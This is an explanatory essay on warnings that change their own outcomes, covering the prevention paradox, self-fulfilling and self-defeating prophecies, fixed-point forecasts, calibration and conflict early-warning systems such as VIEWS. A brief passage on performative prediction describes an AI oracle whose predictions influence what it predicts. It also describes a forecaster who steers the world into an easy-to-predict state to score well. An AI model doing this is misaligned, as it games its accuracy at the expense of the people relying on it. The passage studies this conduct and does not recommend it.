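# Warnings that change their own outcomes in conflict prediction and AI risk

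## What makes a warning hard to judge

Early warning means forecasting a harm, such as a war, an epidemic or a financial crash, early enough for people to do something about it. Governments, international organisations and universities run early-warning systems for armed conflict, and many AI researchers have issued warnings about the technology they work on. These warnings are hard to judge because people who heed one may prevent the harm it predicted. The record then shows a predicted disaster that did not happen, just as it would if the warning had been mistaken.

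*Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward 2013) lists Tanzania, with Kenya and Romania, among the countries for which a statistical model gives a fairly high cumulative probability of civil war, meaning the chance of an outbreak at some point over a period of years. Tanzania has had violent elections, but no civil war since independence. Ward tested the model on past years, so no government can have acted on the result. But if the Tanzanian government had received it as a warning and responded with talks between the parties and money for the poorer regions, the peace that followed would have two possible explanations. The model may have been wrong about Tanzania, because people there had ways of settling disputes that its variables missed, and the government's response changed nothing. Or the danger may have been real, and the response removed it. Nothing that happened in Tanzania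 would contradict either explanation, because they differ only over what would have happened if the government had not acted.

### Forecasts, warnings and what follows them

A *forecast* states how likely an event is within a given time, such as a 20 per cent chance of civil war in a particular country within five years. A *warning* is a forecast of harm that someone issues to prompt action. Dorn, in *Early Warning of Armed Conflict*, an introduction for courses on peacekeeping, traces the practice back to soothsayers and observes that the aim has usually been to avoid the danger, or at least to be better prepared for it. People who issue warnings therefore tend to hope that they will turn out to be wrong.

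A *false positive* is a warning that no event follows, whatever the reason. It is a *false alarm* if the event would not have happened even if nobody had acted, and an *averted event* if it would have happened had nobody acted on the warning. Everyday speech calls every false positive a false alarm, which assumes that none of them were averted events. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the warning or the response. Anyone with a newspaper archive can count false positives, but counting the false alarms among them requires a claim about the counterfactual, which nobody observed.

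A false alarm can happen without anyone making a mistake. If a forecaster gives a country a 20 per cent chance of war, we should expect peace four times out of five. The *base rate* of an event is how often it happens in general, before anything particular is known about the case. For civil war it is low, because very few countries have one break out in any given year. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to think a country several times more likely than average to have a civil war and still put the chance well below one half. Most countries with such a forecast will stay at peace with or without anyone's help.

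Whether somebody gave a warning, whether anybody acted and whether the event happened make eight combinations:

| Warned? | Acted? | Happened? | What the case may be | Do the facts alone decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The response fell short, or the warning helped to bring the event on | **No** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Averted event or false alarm | **No** |
| Yes | No | Yes | Accurate warning without a response | Yes |
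| Yes | No | No | False alarm | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed event, despite precautions | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Quiet prevention, or no danger in the first place | **No** |
| No | No | Yes | Missed event | Yes |
| No | No | No | Silence was right | Yes |

Rwanda in 1994 is the standard example of an accurate warning without a response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from *Deadly Conflicts* uses it to argue that observers can foresee most deadly conflicts, and that the difficulty lies in turning early information into early action. People who study conflict prevention call this the warning-response gap. The accuracy of the Rwanda warnings is easy to judge because the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force while the killing was under way, and hardly anyone disputes that the danger was as grave as forecasters had warned.

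When a war follows both a warning and a response, it may usually confirm the forecast, but the warning can also have helped cause the war by frightening the parties into arming. In a stranger case, people take precautions without any warning, and this may be what happened in Tanzania. Julius Nyerere, its first president, promoted Swahili as a common language and kept ethnic appeals out of politics, and many scholars give that policy part of the credit for the country's peace. If they are right, an observer in the 1960s who saw no need to warn of civil war was missing a danger that Nyerere was already removing, but if they are wrong, there was little to warn about.

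The table also treats action as a matter of yes or no, which it rarely is. A government that hears a serious warning of war nearly always does something, such as sending an envoy, moving some police or making a speech. Few warnings are therefore followed by neither action nor war, the only case in the table that is indisputably a false alarm. Those few are also a poor sample, because people are most likely to ignore warnings they already find unconvincing, so counting them can't show how often good forecasters raise false alarms.

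### The two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The confusion over successful responses is popularly called the *prevention paradox*. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who described a paradox of that name in 1981, used it for a different problem, that a measure can do a population a great deal of good while offering little to each person who takes part. He was writing about heart disease. Most people with slightly raised blood pressure will stay well for years whatever they do. If all of them lower it a little, the country has far fewer heart attacks, but each person is unlikely to be one of those saved. Rose illustrated the arithmetic with Down's syndrome. Mothers under thirty each ran a very small risk of having a child with the condition, but they were so numerous that they accounted for about half of all cases, while mothers of forty and over, at far higher risk, accounted for 13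 per cent. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes how a policy can be "brilliant for the population" and of only marginal use to any individual in it.

Rose's paradox doesn't involve a forecast that changes its own outcome. It would hold even if everyone knew the exact risks.

In the popular sense, the paradox is that successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated. This is also called the *preparedness paradox*, though General Omar Bradley used that phrase before a US Senate subcommittee in 1949 to mean that a country can bankrupt itself by paying for an army it needs. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. He gives the example of a critic who called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion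 and skin cancer exaggerated, without considering that governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. Tabarrok thinks the paradox does lasting damage because politicians learn that they are rewarded for dealing with emergencies but not for avoiding them. He connects this with the UK Covid inquiry's finding that British planners had prepared for the impact of a pandemic rather than for preventing its spread.

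Tabarrok's paradox explains why the public may misjudge a good warning and give the prophet no credit, but it doesn't help determine which warnings were good. A prophet who was wrong, but whom people believed, will also go without credit and can cite the paradox in their defense.

Rose's meaning and the popular one overlap in places, which may be why they became confused. Rose himself remarked that preventive medicine wins few grateful patients, because its success is a non-event. The two meanings are closer still in the case of vaccination. Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox* (2026), an entry in the glossary of Germany's federal public health institute, sets out Rose's paradox and then notes that writers on vaccination use the term differently. Where most people accept a vaccine, the disease becomes rare and the public forgets what it looked like, so rare side effects seem worse than the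 infection. Trust falls, fewer people vaccinate and the disease can return, after which willingness to vaccinate may rise again. The vaccine's critics have attributed the low number of cases to the disease itself, when it is partly due to the vaccine.

Covid-19 brought the popular sense of "prevention paradox" into general use. In the spring of 2020 several European countries shut down early enough to keep their hospitals from overflowing, and people immediately began to ask whether the shutdown had been necessary. The virologist Christian Drosten, then the best-known scientific voice in Germany, called this the prevention paradox in a newspaper interview that April. Some writers correctly objected that the term already referred to Rose's idea and that the right term was "self-defeating prophecy", but this had little effect on how people used it.

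The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry used that older term the same month. His *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* recounts how a team at Imperial College London published a report on 16 March 2020 that modelled several scenarios. If the virus spread unchecked, about half a million people in the UK would die. Under the milder policy that the government then favoured, about 250,000 would die, and the need for intensive care would be eight times the number of beds. Within days the government adopted much stricter measures. When Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered the expected number of deaths, sceptics announced that he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered the figure because of the new measures, and that his estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed.

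Boudry grants that the Imperial model may have contained errors, but argues that critics of the lockdown should compare its costs with the deaths that would have occurred without it, not with the actual death toll. This is surely right, but the same standard applies to defenders of a warning, and Boudry applies it mostly to critics. He reproaches the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for listing the swine flu of 2009 among epidemics that killed fewer people than officials had feared, without considering what the officials did to reduce the deaths. Gigerenzer did leave that out, but Boudry offers no evidence that the measures account for the mild outcome. A virus that was less deadly than people first feared could also explain it. Pointing to the counterfactual shows that the sceptic's argument is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the forecaster was right.

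### Merton's prophecies

The idea that a prediction can undo itself is much older than the pandemic. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton brought it into social science in 1936, in an article on why purposeful actions have unintended consequences. According to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, Merton's list of causes ranged from ignorance and error to public predictions. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer and fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised in response, and their collective bargaining slowed the development Marx had described. A forecast that makes itself less accurate by changing the outcome is a *self-defeating forecast*.

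In 1948 Merton described the opposite of a warning that prevents what it predicts, and called it the *self-fulfilling prophecy*. His example was the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it could not pay its depositors. They rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton invented the bank as a "parable", as Biggs points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), though later writers sometimes treat it as a real episode from the Depression. Merton's main concern in the essay was racial discrimination. He reserved the term for beliefs that were false at the start and became true because people acted on them. A wider definition is more useful for warnings. Under it, a forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it moves the outcome towards what was forecast, whether or not it was false at the start. A forecast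 is *reflexive* if it changes the chance of the event it is about, in either direction.

A single forecast can push an outcome in opposite directions. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, describes a central bank that publishes a credible forecast of higher inflation. Workers ask for higher wages and firms raise their prices, which pushes inflation up, while the government and the bank itself act to bring it down. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances. Sometimes a forecaster can allow for these reactions and find a figure that is still correct after people respond to it, called a fixed point. But a warning is meant to provoke as strong a reaction as possible. If a forecast of war prompts an envoy to fly in, the forecaster has no reason to regret the lost accuracy.

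### Why rare and grave events are the worst case

Warnings of war or AI catastrophe are hard to judge because these events are both grave and rare. People often act on a warning of something grave, which can change the outcome and leave it unclear whether the warning was right. Since the events are rare, there are few clear results to begin with, and each doubtful one matters more. Most forecasts are easier to judge. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no effect on the moon, and a forecaster of ordinary events soon collects so many results that a few doubtful ones hardly matter.

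Warnings of rare events are hard to judge because there are few cases to count. If an event happens once in fifty years, a forecaster who puts the chance at 2 per cent a year and one who puts it at 4 per cent will have identical records for most of their careers, and a single averted war wrongly listed as a false alarm could change the verdict on either of them. People also act on warnings of grave events, and the worse the outcome, the stronger their motive to prevent it. No government would agree to ignore half of its warnings of genocide so that researchers could see what happened. The cases that would reveal a false alarm, where nobody acted on the warning, are therefore rarest where a false alarm would do the most harm. The usual rules for scoring forecasts do not solve this, since they compare the stated chance with what happened and so count a prevented war against the person who warned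 of it.

Comparing places can make up for some of what is missing, though how much depends on the subject. Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, and governments responded in very different ways. Italy ran about ten days ahead of the rest of Europe, so Boudry could call it a crystal ball for its neighbours. Wars offer less to compare, but there are nearly two hundred countries and many decades of records, and a researcher can look for places that resembled Tanzania but had no Nyerere. Countries also prepared to very different degrees for the year 2000 computer problem. A worldwide catastrophe from AI would leave no unaffected country to compare. None has ever happened, so forecasters have no base rate and must argue from mechanisms and analogies.

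Forecasters must also guess how people will respond, and many do so without saying it. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this partly explains why people who have thought hard about AI risk give such different estimates of it. Some assume that companies will spend heavily on safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others assume neither. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, meaning the *default risk*, which is the chance if nobody takes any further action. Another says 5 per cent, meaning the chance all things considered, including the laws that warnings such as the first are likely to bring about. The two may not disagree about anything. If those laws pass and ten years go by without a catastrophe, the public will probably conclude that the first forecaster exaggerated, even though the 30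 per cent figure applied to a world without the laws. The essay recommends *conditional forecasts*, which state the chance of an event under each possible response, so that readers can at least see which figure applies to the response that occurred.

Some people warn that AI could cause human extinction. If that happened, no one would be left to record that the warning had come true, so people can only ever observe years in which extinction did not happen. A long run of such years is some evidence that the yearly risk is not very high.

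## How publishing a forecast changes the odds

A forecast of war can change the chance of war only if people learn of it, believe it and act on it, and their actions make a difference. In a standard example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. The philosopher Roger Buck discussed the case in 1963, and Harel uses it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) to argue that the growers' reaction matters more than the act of publishing.

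A forecast can change the outcome only if people read it, believe it and act on it. Those who believe it may not act, because they lack money or authority or expect others to do the work. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. In a drought, a hermit who sees that a warning has convinced his neighbours to save water has a reason to water his lawn, because the reservoir no longer seems to be in danger. People may also act without affecting the cause. For example, sending an envoy won't help if the government that receives him has already decided to invade.

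Harel offers the snow leopard as a case where a warning led to action that prevented the predicted outcome. Some decades ago many zoologists expected the species to die out soon, governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered. The case is less clear than he suggests, because the assessors still thought the population was shrinking, and better estimates of its size had a lot to do with the new category. The original warning may have been partly a false alarm caused by a counting error.

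### The risk once the forecast is out

A single function, *q(p)*, can represent all these links. It gives the true chance of the event after people have read the published forecast *p* and taken any action in response. For an eclipse, *q* stays the same whatever the forecast. Where *q* falls as *p* rises, warnings reduce the danger.

Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* changes the risk of war to *q(p)* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster publishes nothing, nobody reacts and the risk is 60 per cent. If she publishes that figure, the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. Her forecast was correct when she wrote it but is now twice the actual risk. If she publishes 30 per cent instead, the milder warning brings a milder response and the risk is 45 per cent. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is the fixed point, 40 per cent, where *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

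So publishing the accurate forecast of 40 per cent leaves a 40 per cent chance of war, while publishing the inaccurate forecast of 60 per cent leaves a 30 per cent chance. A forecaster who cares only about being right will publish the figure that leaves more danger. Announcing that war is certain would reduce the risk further, to 10 per cent, but she would be wrong nine times out of ten.

### Morgenstern's pessimism and the replies of 1954

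Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 thesis that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. He thought the same held for predictions about society in general, but not for predictions about nature.

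Morgenstern's favourite illustration was Sherlock Holmes on the train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can get off early at Canterbury, but if Moriarty foresees that, he will get off there too. Holmes should then stay on, but Moriarty may foresee that as well. Despite his pessimism about forecasting, Morgenstern directed Austria's institute for research on business cycles from 1931 to 1938.

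Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three assumed that a forecaster can make a correct *private* prediction, one that nobody else hears, and asked whether she could also make a correct public one. They concluded that she can, under conditions that sound mild.

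Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing. On a square, the published forecast runs from 0 to 100 per cent along the bottom, and the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 100 per cent up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve *q*, which shows the outcome for each forecast, starts on the left edge and ends on the right edge. The left edge lies above the diagonal and the right edge below it, so a curve drawn without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. Wherever it does, the forecast comes true after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani's version uses the same idea but covers many variables at once, so it needs a harder theorem, Brouwer's. The outcome must have limits and respond *continuously* to the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

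### When the response jumps

Governments often act only once a forecast passes some threshold. Suppose a government will act only if the forecast risk of war is above 50 per cent, and that acting cuts the risk from 80 per cent to 10. If the forecaster publishes 50 per cent or less, the government does nothing and the risk is 80 per cent. If she publishes more than 50, the government acts and the risk is 10 per cent. No single figure she publishes can be correct, even if she knows the government's threshold, the state of both armies and the exact effect of every measure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19, where officials order social distancing only when the forecast of a wave is above one half. Its solution is a conditional forecast. In the war example, the forecaster would publish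 "80 per cent if you do nothing and 10 per cent if you act", which is correct whatever the government does.

The jump disappears if the government's threshold is uncertain. Suppose the chance of action is zero at a forecast of 40 per cent and rises linearly to one at 60 per cent. Between those points *q(p)* = 0.8 − 0.7 × (*p* − 0.4)/0.2, which equals *p* at about 0.49. If the forecaster publishes 49 per cent, the government acts in about 44 cases out of 100, and the overall risk is about 49 per cent.

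The table sets the three responses side by side, with the forecasts that come true in bold.

| Published forecast | Risk if the response grows steadily | Risk if the government acts only above 50% | Risk if the chance of action climbs from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | **40%** | 80% | 80% |
| 49% | 36% | 80% | **49%** |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

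The 49 per cent forecast is correct only as an average. The risk is 80 per cent if the government stays idle and 10 per cent if it acts, so it is not close to 49 per cent in any single crisis. The forecaster gets the average right by leaving the government unsure whether to act. If she publishes 60 per cent instead, the government acts and the risk falls to 10 per cent.

She may also have trouble finding the correct figure. Suppose that in each round she publishes the risk that followed her last forecast. This works when the response grows steadily with the forecast. Starting from 60 per cent, she goes to 30, 45, 37.5 and then about 41, halving the error each time. But if the chance of action climbs steeply, she can start at 50 per cent, only a point from the correct figure, and go to 45, 62.5, 10 and 80, then swing between 10 and 80 for ever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem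 of this kind for machine learning, where engineers routinely retrain a model on data that its earlier version has influenced. Retraining settles down only if the data respond mildly enough to the model. Both sequences assume that the forecaster can observe the risk after every round, but a forecaster of wars sees only whether a war broke out.

### How often the conditions hold

Harel collects several arguments that real responses are seldom continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can win 40 or 50 per cent of the vote but not 42, so the outcome moves in steps. Newspapers round their polls, and voters round them further. Shoppers treat a price of 40 dollars as quite different from 39.99. The voting examples matter little in practice, because in a country of millions the steps are tiny and a forecast that is off by one vote is accurate enough. Whole numbers are also not a problem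 when the forecaster predicts a probability, as most forecasters of war do, because a probability can take any value even though the event either happens or doesn't. The price example is more serious because people react sharply at one particular number, as do governments that tie a decision to a threshold.

A less obvious condition is that the forecaster must know *q*. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe her, because the correct forecast is different for every degree of belief. If the steady response were only half as strong, because half the audience ignored the forecast, *q(p)* would be 0.6 − 0.25*p* and the correct forecast would be 48 per cent. If she assumed full belief and published 40 per cent, the risk would be 50 per cent. So a correct forecast may exist even if nobody is able to know what it is.

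Palacio-Vera shows that a forecaster can sometimes publish a correct forecast without knowing how far the public believes her. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and if there are enough hermits among them, things settle down and such a forecast becomes possible. That may describe drivers choosing a route every morning, but countries don't go to the brink of war often enough for anybody to learn this way.

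Even in markets, correct public forecasts may be possible less often than the 1954 proofs suggest. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

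### Calibrated forecasts

The most general answer to Morgenstern so far is Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Perdomo requires forecasts to be *calibrated* rather than correct in every case, which means that about 30 per cent of the events given a 30 per cent chance happen. He also uses a stricter version, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to stay calibrated when cases are sorted by further features, such as region or income, from a list fixed in advance. He proves that a forecaster can always find such forecasts, however people react to them, even if a small change in the forecast changes the reaction abruptly. The forecaster can also find them efficiently, with an error that roughly halves each time the number of cases to learn from quadruples.

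This is consistent with the example of the government with the 50 per cent threshold, because the forecasts may be random. In four crises out of seven, the forecaster publishes exactly 50 per cent, the government stays idle and the risk of war is 80 per cent. In the other three, she publishes slightly over 50 per cent, the government acts and the risk is 10 per cent. Her forecasts average about 50 per cent, and war breaks out in half of the crises on average. But war follows a forecast of exactly 50 per cent eight times as often as it follows the slightly higher one, so the guarantee holds only for tests too coarse to distinguish the two forecasts.

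Perdomo then shows that calibrated forecasts may be useless. Suppose a bank's depositors all withdraw their money if the published chance of failure is above 50 per cent, leave it in if the chance is below 50 per cent, and decide together by a single coin toss if it is exactly 50 per cent. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, because the bank fails half the time. But her forecast gives no information about whether the bank will fail, and under the usual penalty, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it scores worse than any other number would have. If she had said zero, she would have been calibrated with a perfect score, and the bank would have survived. The bank is not Perdomo's example, but he proves that a forecast can, like this one, pass every test of calibration and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

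*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a result of the same kind by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. They considered an AI oracle whose predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. In most settings, the oracle can find a prediction that is exactly right once published, but such a prediction can still score arbitrarily badly. They then looked for ways to train the oracle towards the ones that score well.

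A forecast can also score well when the outcome is bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well when forecasts have effects. A forecaster can learn how the world works or steer it towards a state that is easy to predict. A forecaster who told the depositors that failure was certain would also get a perfect score.

The data don't show whether a forecaster has steered outcomes. Perdomo remarks that an observer who saw only a calibrated forecaster's results might think the forecasts had no influence and were simply very good. Excellent calibration therefore doesn't show whether a warning office has prevented many wars or none.

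### Reactions that are hard to foresee

Everything so far assumes that *q* exists and that people respond to the danger, not to the forecaster. Harel sorts self-defeating cases by whether these assumptions hold. He calls the reaction *weak* if the forecaster could predict it and nobody is trying to prove her wrong. The reactions of the wheat growers and of the government with the threshold are weak in this sense. A correct forecast may or may not exist in such cases, depending on whether the response jumps.

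The reaction is *strong* if nobody could have predicted it, though again nobody is trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly works out that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. The announcement horrifies an engineer, who invents one that can. Harel holds that a correct public prediction is always impossible here, because nobody can write down a response function that includes an invention not yet made. That claim goes too far if the forecaster uses probabilities. She can't describe the invention, but she can estimate that people with a hundred days and every reason to try have perhaps one chance in five of finding something, and publish an 80 per cent chance of impact. Her guess may be poor, but it is the same kind of guess that forecasters make about a new president or a change of mood in the army.

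Lastly, Harel calls the reaction *vicious* if people set out to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first. They thought it had no practical importance, but Harel thinks it may have some. If a ministry caps the price of wheat, for example, growers might produce less than the ministry's economist predicted, at some cost to themselves, to discredit her forecast and get the minister to raise the price. Shortages often follow price controls, but economists have other explanations for them, and Harel concedes that firms would hide such a plot, so his example shows only that it could happen.

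A forecaster who gives probabilities is still vulnerable to an opponent like this. If she says 50 per cent, he can ensure that the event happens or that it doesn't. But Harel's proof requires the opponent to control the outcome completely. Few people have that much control over whether a war breaks out, and those planning to start it come closest.

### Accuracy or effect

When a correct forecast would leave more danger than an incorrect one, the forecaster has to choose between being right and reducing the danger. In the Bible, Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city, but they repented and God spared it. Levmore (2026) opens *Capital Markets and Oracles* with this story and calls the problem the predictor's dilemma. His own example is a teacher who warns a student that he is likely to fail an important exam. The student is frightened, studies and passes. The teacher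 then looks like a poor judge, and the next student may not listen.

A teacher could say instead, "If you study three hours a day, I predict that you will pass." Nobody can blame her when the student passes. But Levmore supposes that predicting failure is more likely to make the student study, and if so, the teacher protects her reputation but does less to help the student. He doesn't think forecasters always face this dilemma. The student may be grateful to have learned something, whatever he thinks of the teacher's forecast, and a politician who ignores a danger that then arrives is likely to lose office. Levmore also describes a politician who says that the enemy will attack unless the country arms, and that if it does arm, the enemy may arm too, or even strike first, but with less harm. Only peace without rearmament could prove this politician wrong, so the forecast is safe for the politician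 but hard for voters to check.

Choosing not to publish a forecast can also affect the outcome. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service published monthly reports on the American economy, based on indices of speculation, business and money. In the summer of 1929 a statistical assistant noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. The economist W. L. Crum later recalled that he saw no reason for one in the state of business and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source would itself do harm, so he left it out. The crash came that autumn. Neither Crum nor anyone since could know whether the warning would have brought the crash forward or let some people get out of the market in time.

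The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought warnings should be judged by their effect. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had made it possible to destroy the conditions of human life, and that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. He wrote that prophets of doom speak in order to prevent it, so it would be most unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out less badly than they had said, and that being wrong may be to their credit. This last point holds only for alarmists whose warnings did some good, and Jonas, like those who invoke the prevention paradox, doesn't explain how to identify them.

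Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who started from Jonas, wanted a prophecy that could work without becoming false. He called his approach enlightened doomsaying and set it out in a 2002 book. He argues that people know about the great dangers but don't believe what they know, because they picture catastrophe as one of many possible futures, and a catastrophe they avoid never seems to have been real. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as already written into the future and ask what they would do if they were certain of it. This image of the future has to be credible, and repellent enough to make them act. He illustrates the idea with a parable by Günther Anders, in which Noah dresses in mourning for people who will die in a flood tomorrow, and that evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark so that the mourning may turn out to be false.

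Dupuy saw that a prophecy which succeeds in this way refutes itself. His answer was to leave a little uncertainty in it, so that the catastrophe keeps a small weight in the predicted future, much as nuclear deterrence is supposed to work because an accidental war is always possible. In terms of *q(p)*, he is looking for a fixed point close to zero, and one exists if people react strongly enough to small numbers. If a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe were enough to make them do everything they could, and this brought the risk below 2 per cent, there would be a correct forecast below 2 per cent, and accuracy and safety would no longer conflict. They conflict in the worked examples because people act only when the figure is alarming. Dupuy's exercise is meant to change how people react, but he has no evidence that it does so outside academic settings.

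The objection to overstating a danger is that it is dishonest. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider became notorious for a 1989 interview in which he spoke of scary scenarios and said scientists had to find their own balance between being effective and being honest. His critics tended to leave out the next sentence, in which he hoped that this meant being both. Exaggeration also takes a decision away from the people who hear the warning and bear the burden of the precautions. A forecaster who announces that war is certain may reduce the risk to 10 per cent, but by hiding the real figure she prevents others from deciding for themselves whether the precautions are worthwhile. Once audiences suspect that forecasters exaggerate, they will discount every figure, so an honest forecaster has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

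Not every forecast that turns out wrong is an overstatement, however. In the example with the steady response, 60 per cent was the default risk. A forecaster who publishes it as the default risk is not lying, and may still bring the danger down to 30 per cent. She is dishonest only if she lets people think the figure already accounts for their response, or if she publishes a higher one. Labelling the figure honestly may make the warning less effective, because the hermits who read "if nobody acts" may assume that somebody will. If those words reduced the response by a third, publishing 60 per cent would leave a risk of 40 per cent, the same as publishing the forecast that stays correct.

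## What conflict early-warning systems predict and how often they are right

The forecaster in the worked examples knew the exact risk of war. Real forecasters have to estimate it from past wars, and a government deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know how often such estimates have been right.

### From death counts to a forecast

Researchers often test new ways of forecasting conflict against the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which *The geometry of conflict* (2026) treats as the leading benchmark. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS. Every month they publish a forecast of how many people will die in armed conflict in each country, up to three years ahead.

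The main input is a count of past deaths. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program go through news and other reports and record the date, place and number of dead for each deadly event. VIEWS concentrates on state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, so its headline figures leave out gang wars and massacres of unarmed civilians. The VIEWS team adds up the deaths for each country and month, and for Africa and the Middle East also for a grid of squares about 55 kilometres wide. It then attaches about a hundred facts to each record. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) lists their subjects as conflict history, geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and, to some extent, the economy.

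A computer program searches the records for patterns that link the facts known in one month with the deaths some months later. To forecast six months ahead, for example, it compares what researchers knew about each country in January 2010 with the deaths there in July 2010, and does the same for the other months since 1990. It then applies the patterns to the newest data. Different programs find different patterns, so VIEWS combines several. The team can test the result by hiding the later years from the programs and comparing the forecasts for those years with what happened.

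Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that 87 per cent of the country records and 99 per cent of the grid records show no deaths. The most likely toll for a tense but peaceful country is therefore nearly always zero, which is no use as a warning. An average is little better, because an expected toll of 1.2 deaths can mean either that one or two people will certainly die or that there is a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths. Hegre and colleagues therefore ask forecasters for the probability of every possible toll, so that a government can see the small chance of a very large one.

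### Newspapers, mass killings and event counts

The Conflict Forecast, by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, relies mainly on news articles. For *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), they collected more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. A statistical method groups words that tend to appear together into thirty topics, which the researchers label with names such as terror, trade or religion. For each country and month, the model uses each topic's share of the coverage and the time since people last died there in armed conflict. It then estimates the chance that a country now at peace will have at least one such death in the following month.

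The estimate comes from decision trees. A tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its forecast is the share of similar cases in which violence broke out. Violence broke out in 3.8 per cent of the sample's peaceful country-months. In one simplified tree, a single question about how much newspapers had written on international relations splits these into two groups. The chance of an outbreak is 4.1 per cent for countries with little such coverage and 1.9 per cent for the rest. The full model averages 400 trees, each up to eight questions deep.

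The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks the world's countries each year by the risk that a new mass killing of civilians will start there. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, credits it with identifying Ethiopia in 2015 and Myanmar in 2016 as high-risk countries before mass killings began. We can't tell much about the ranking's accuracy from these two successes without knowing how many other countries ranked as high but had no new mass killing.

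ACLED, a non-profit that pays about 150 researchers to record political violence, runs a model, CAST, that forecasts the number of violent events up to six months ahead. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where rival criminal factions were already fighting, would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023.

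### Twelve warnings for one new war

In *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) tested a forerunner of their news model on years it had not seen. The model had to predict, a year before they began, wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It could catch almost 90 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 20 per cent. They concluded that a government wanting to act on every warning would receive about twelve warnings for every war correctly predicted.

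A new civil war begins in about 2 per cent of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or 20 in every 1,000. The model gives a warning for 90 per cent of those 20 outbreaks, which is 18. It also gives a warning in 20 per cent of the 980 country-years without an outbreak, which is 196. The government therefore receives 214 warnings, or about 11.9 for each outbreak the model catches.

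In this calculation the false positive rate is the share of peaceful country-years in which the model gives a warning. It is easily confused with the share of warnings not followed by war, which is how Mueller and Rauh's column defines it at one point. Under that definition, a rate of 20 per cent would mean that four in five warnings were correct. In this calculation, 196 of the 214 warnings, or 92 per cent, are not followed by war.

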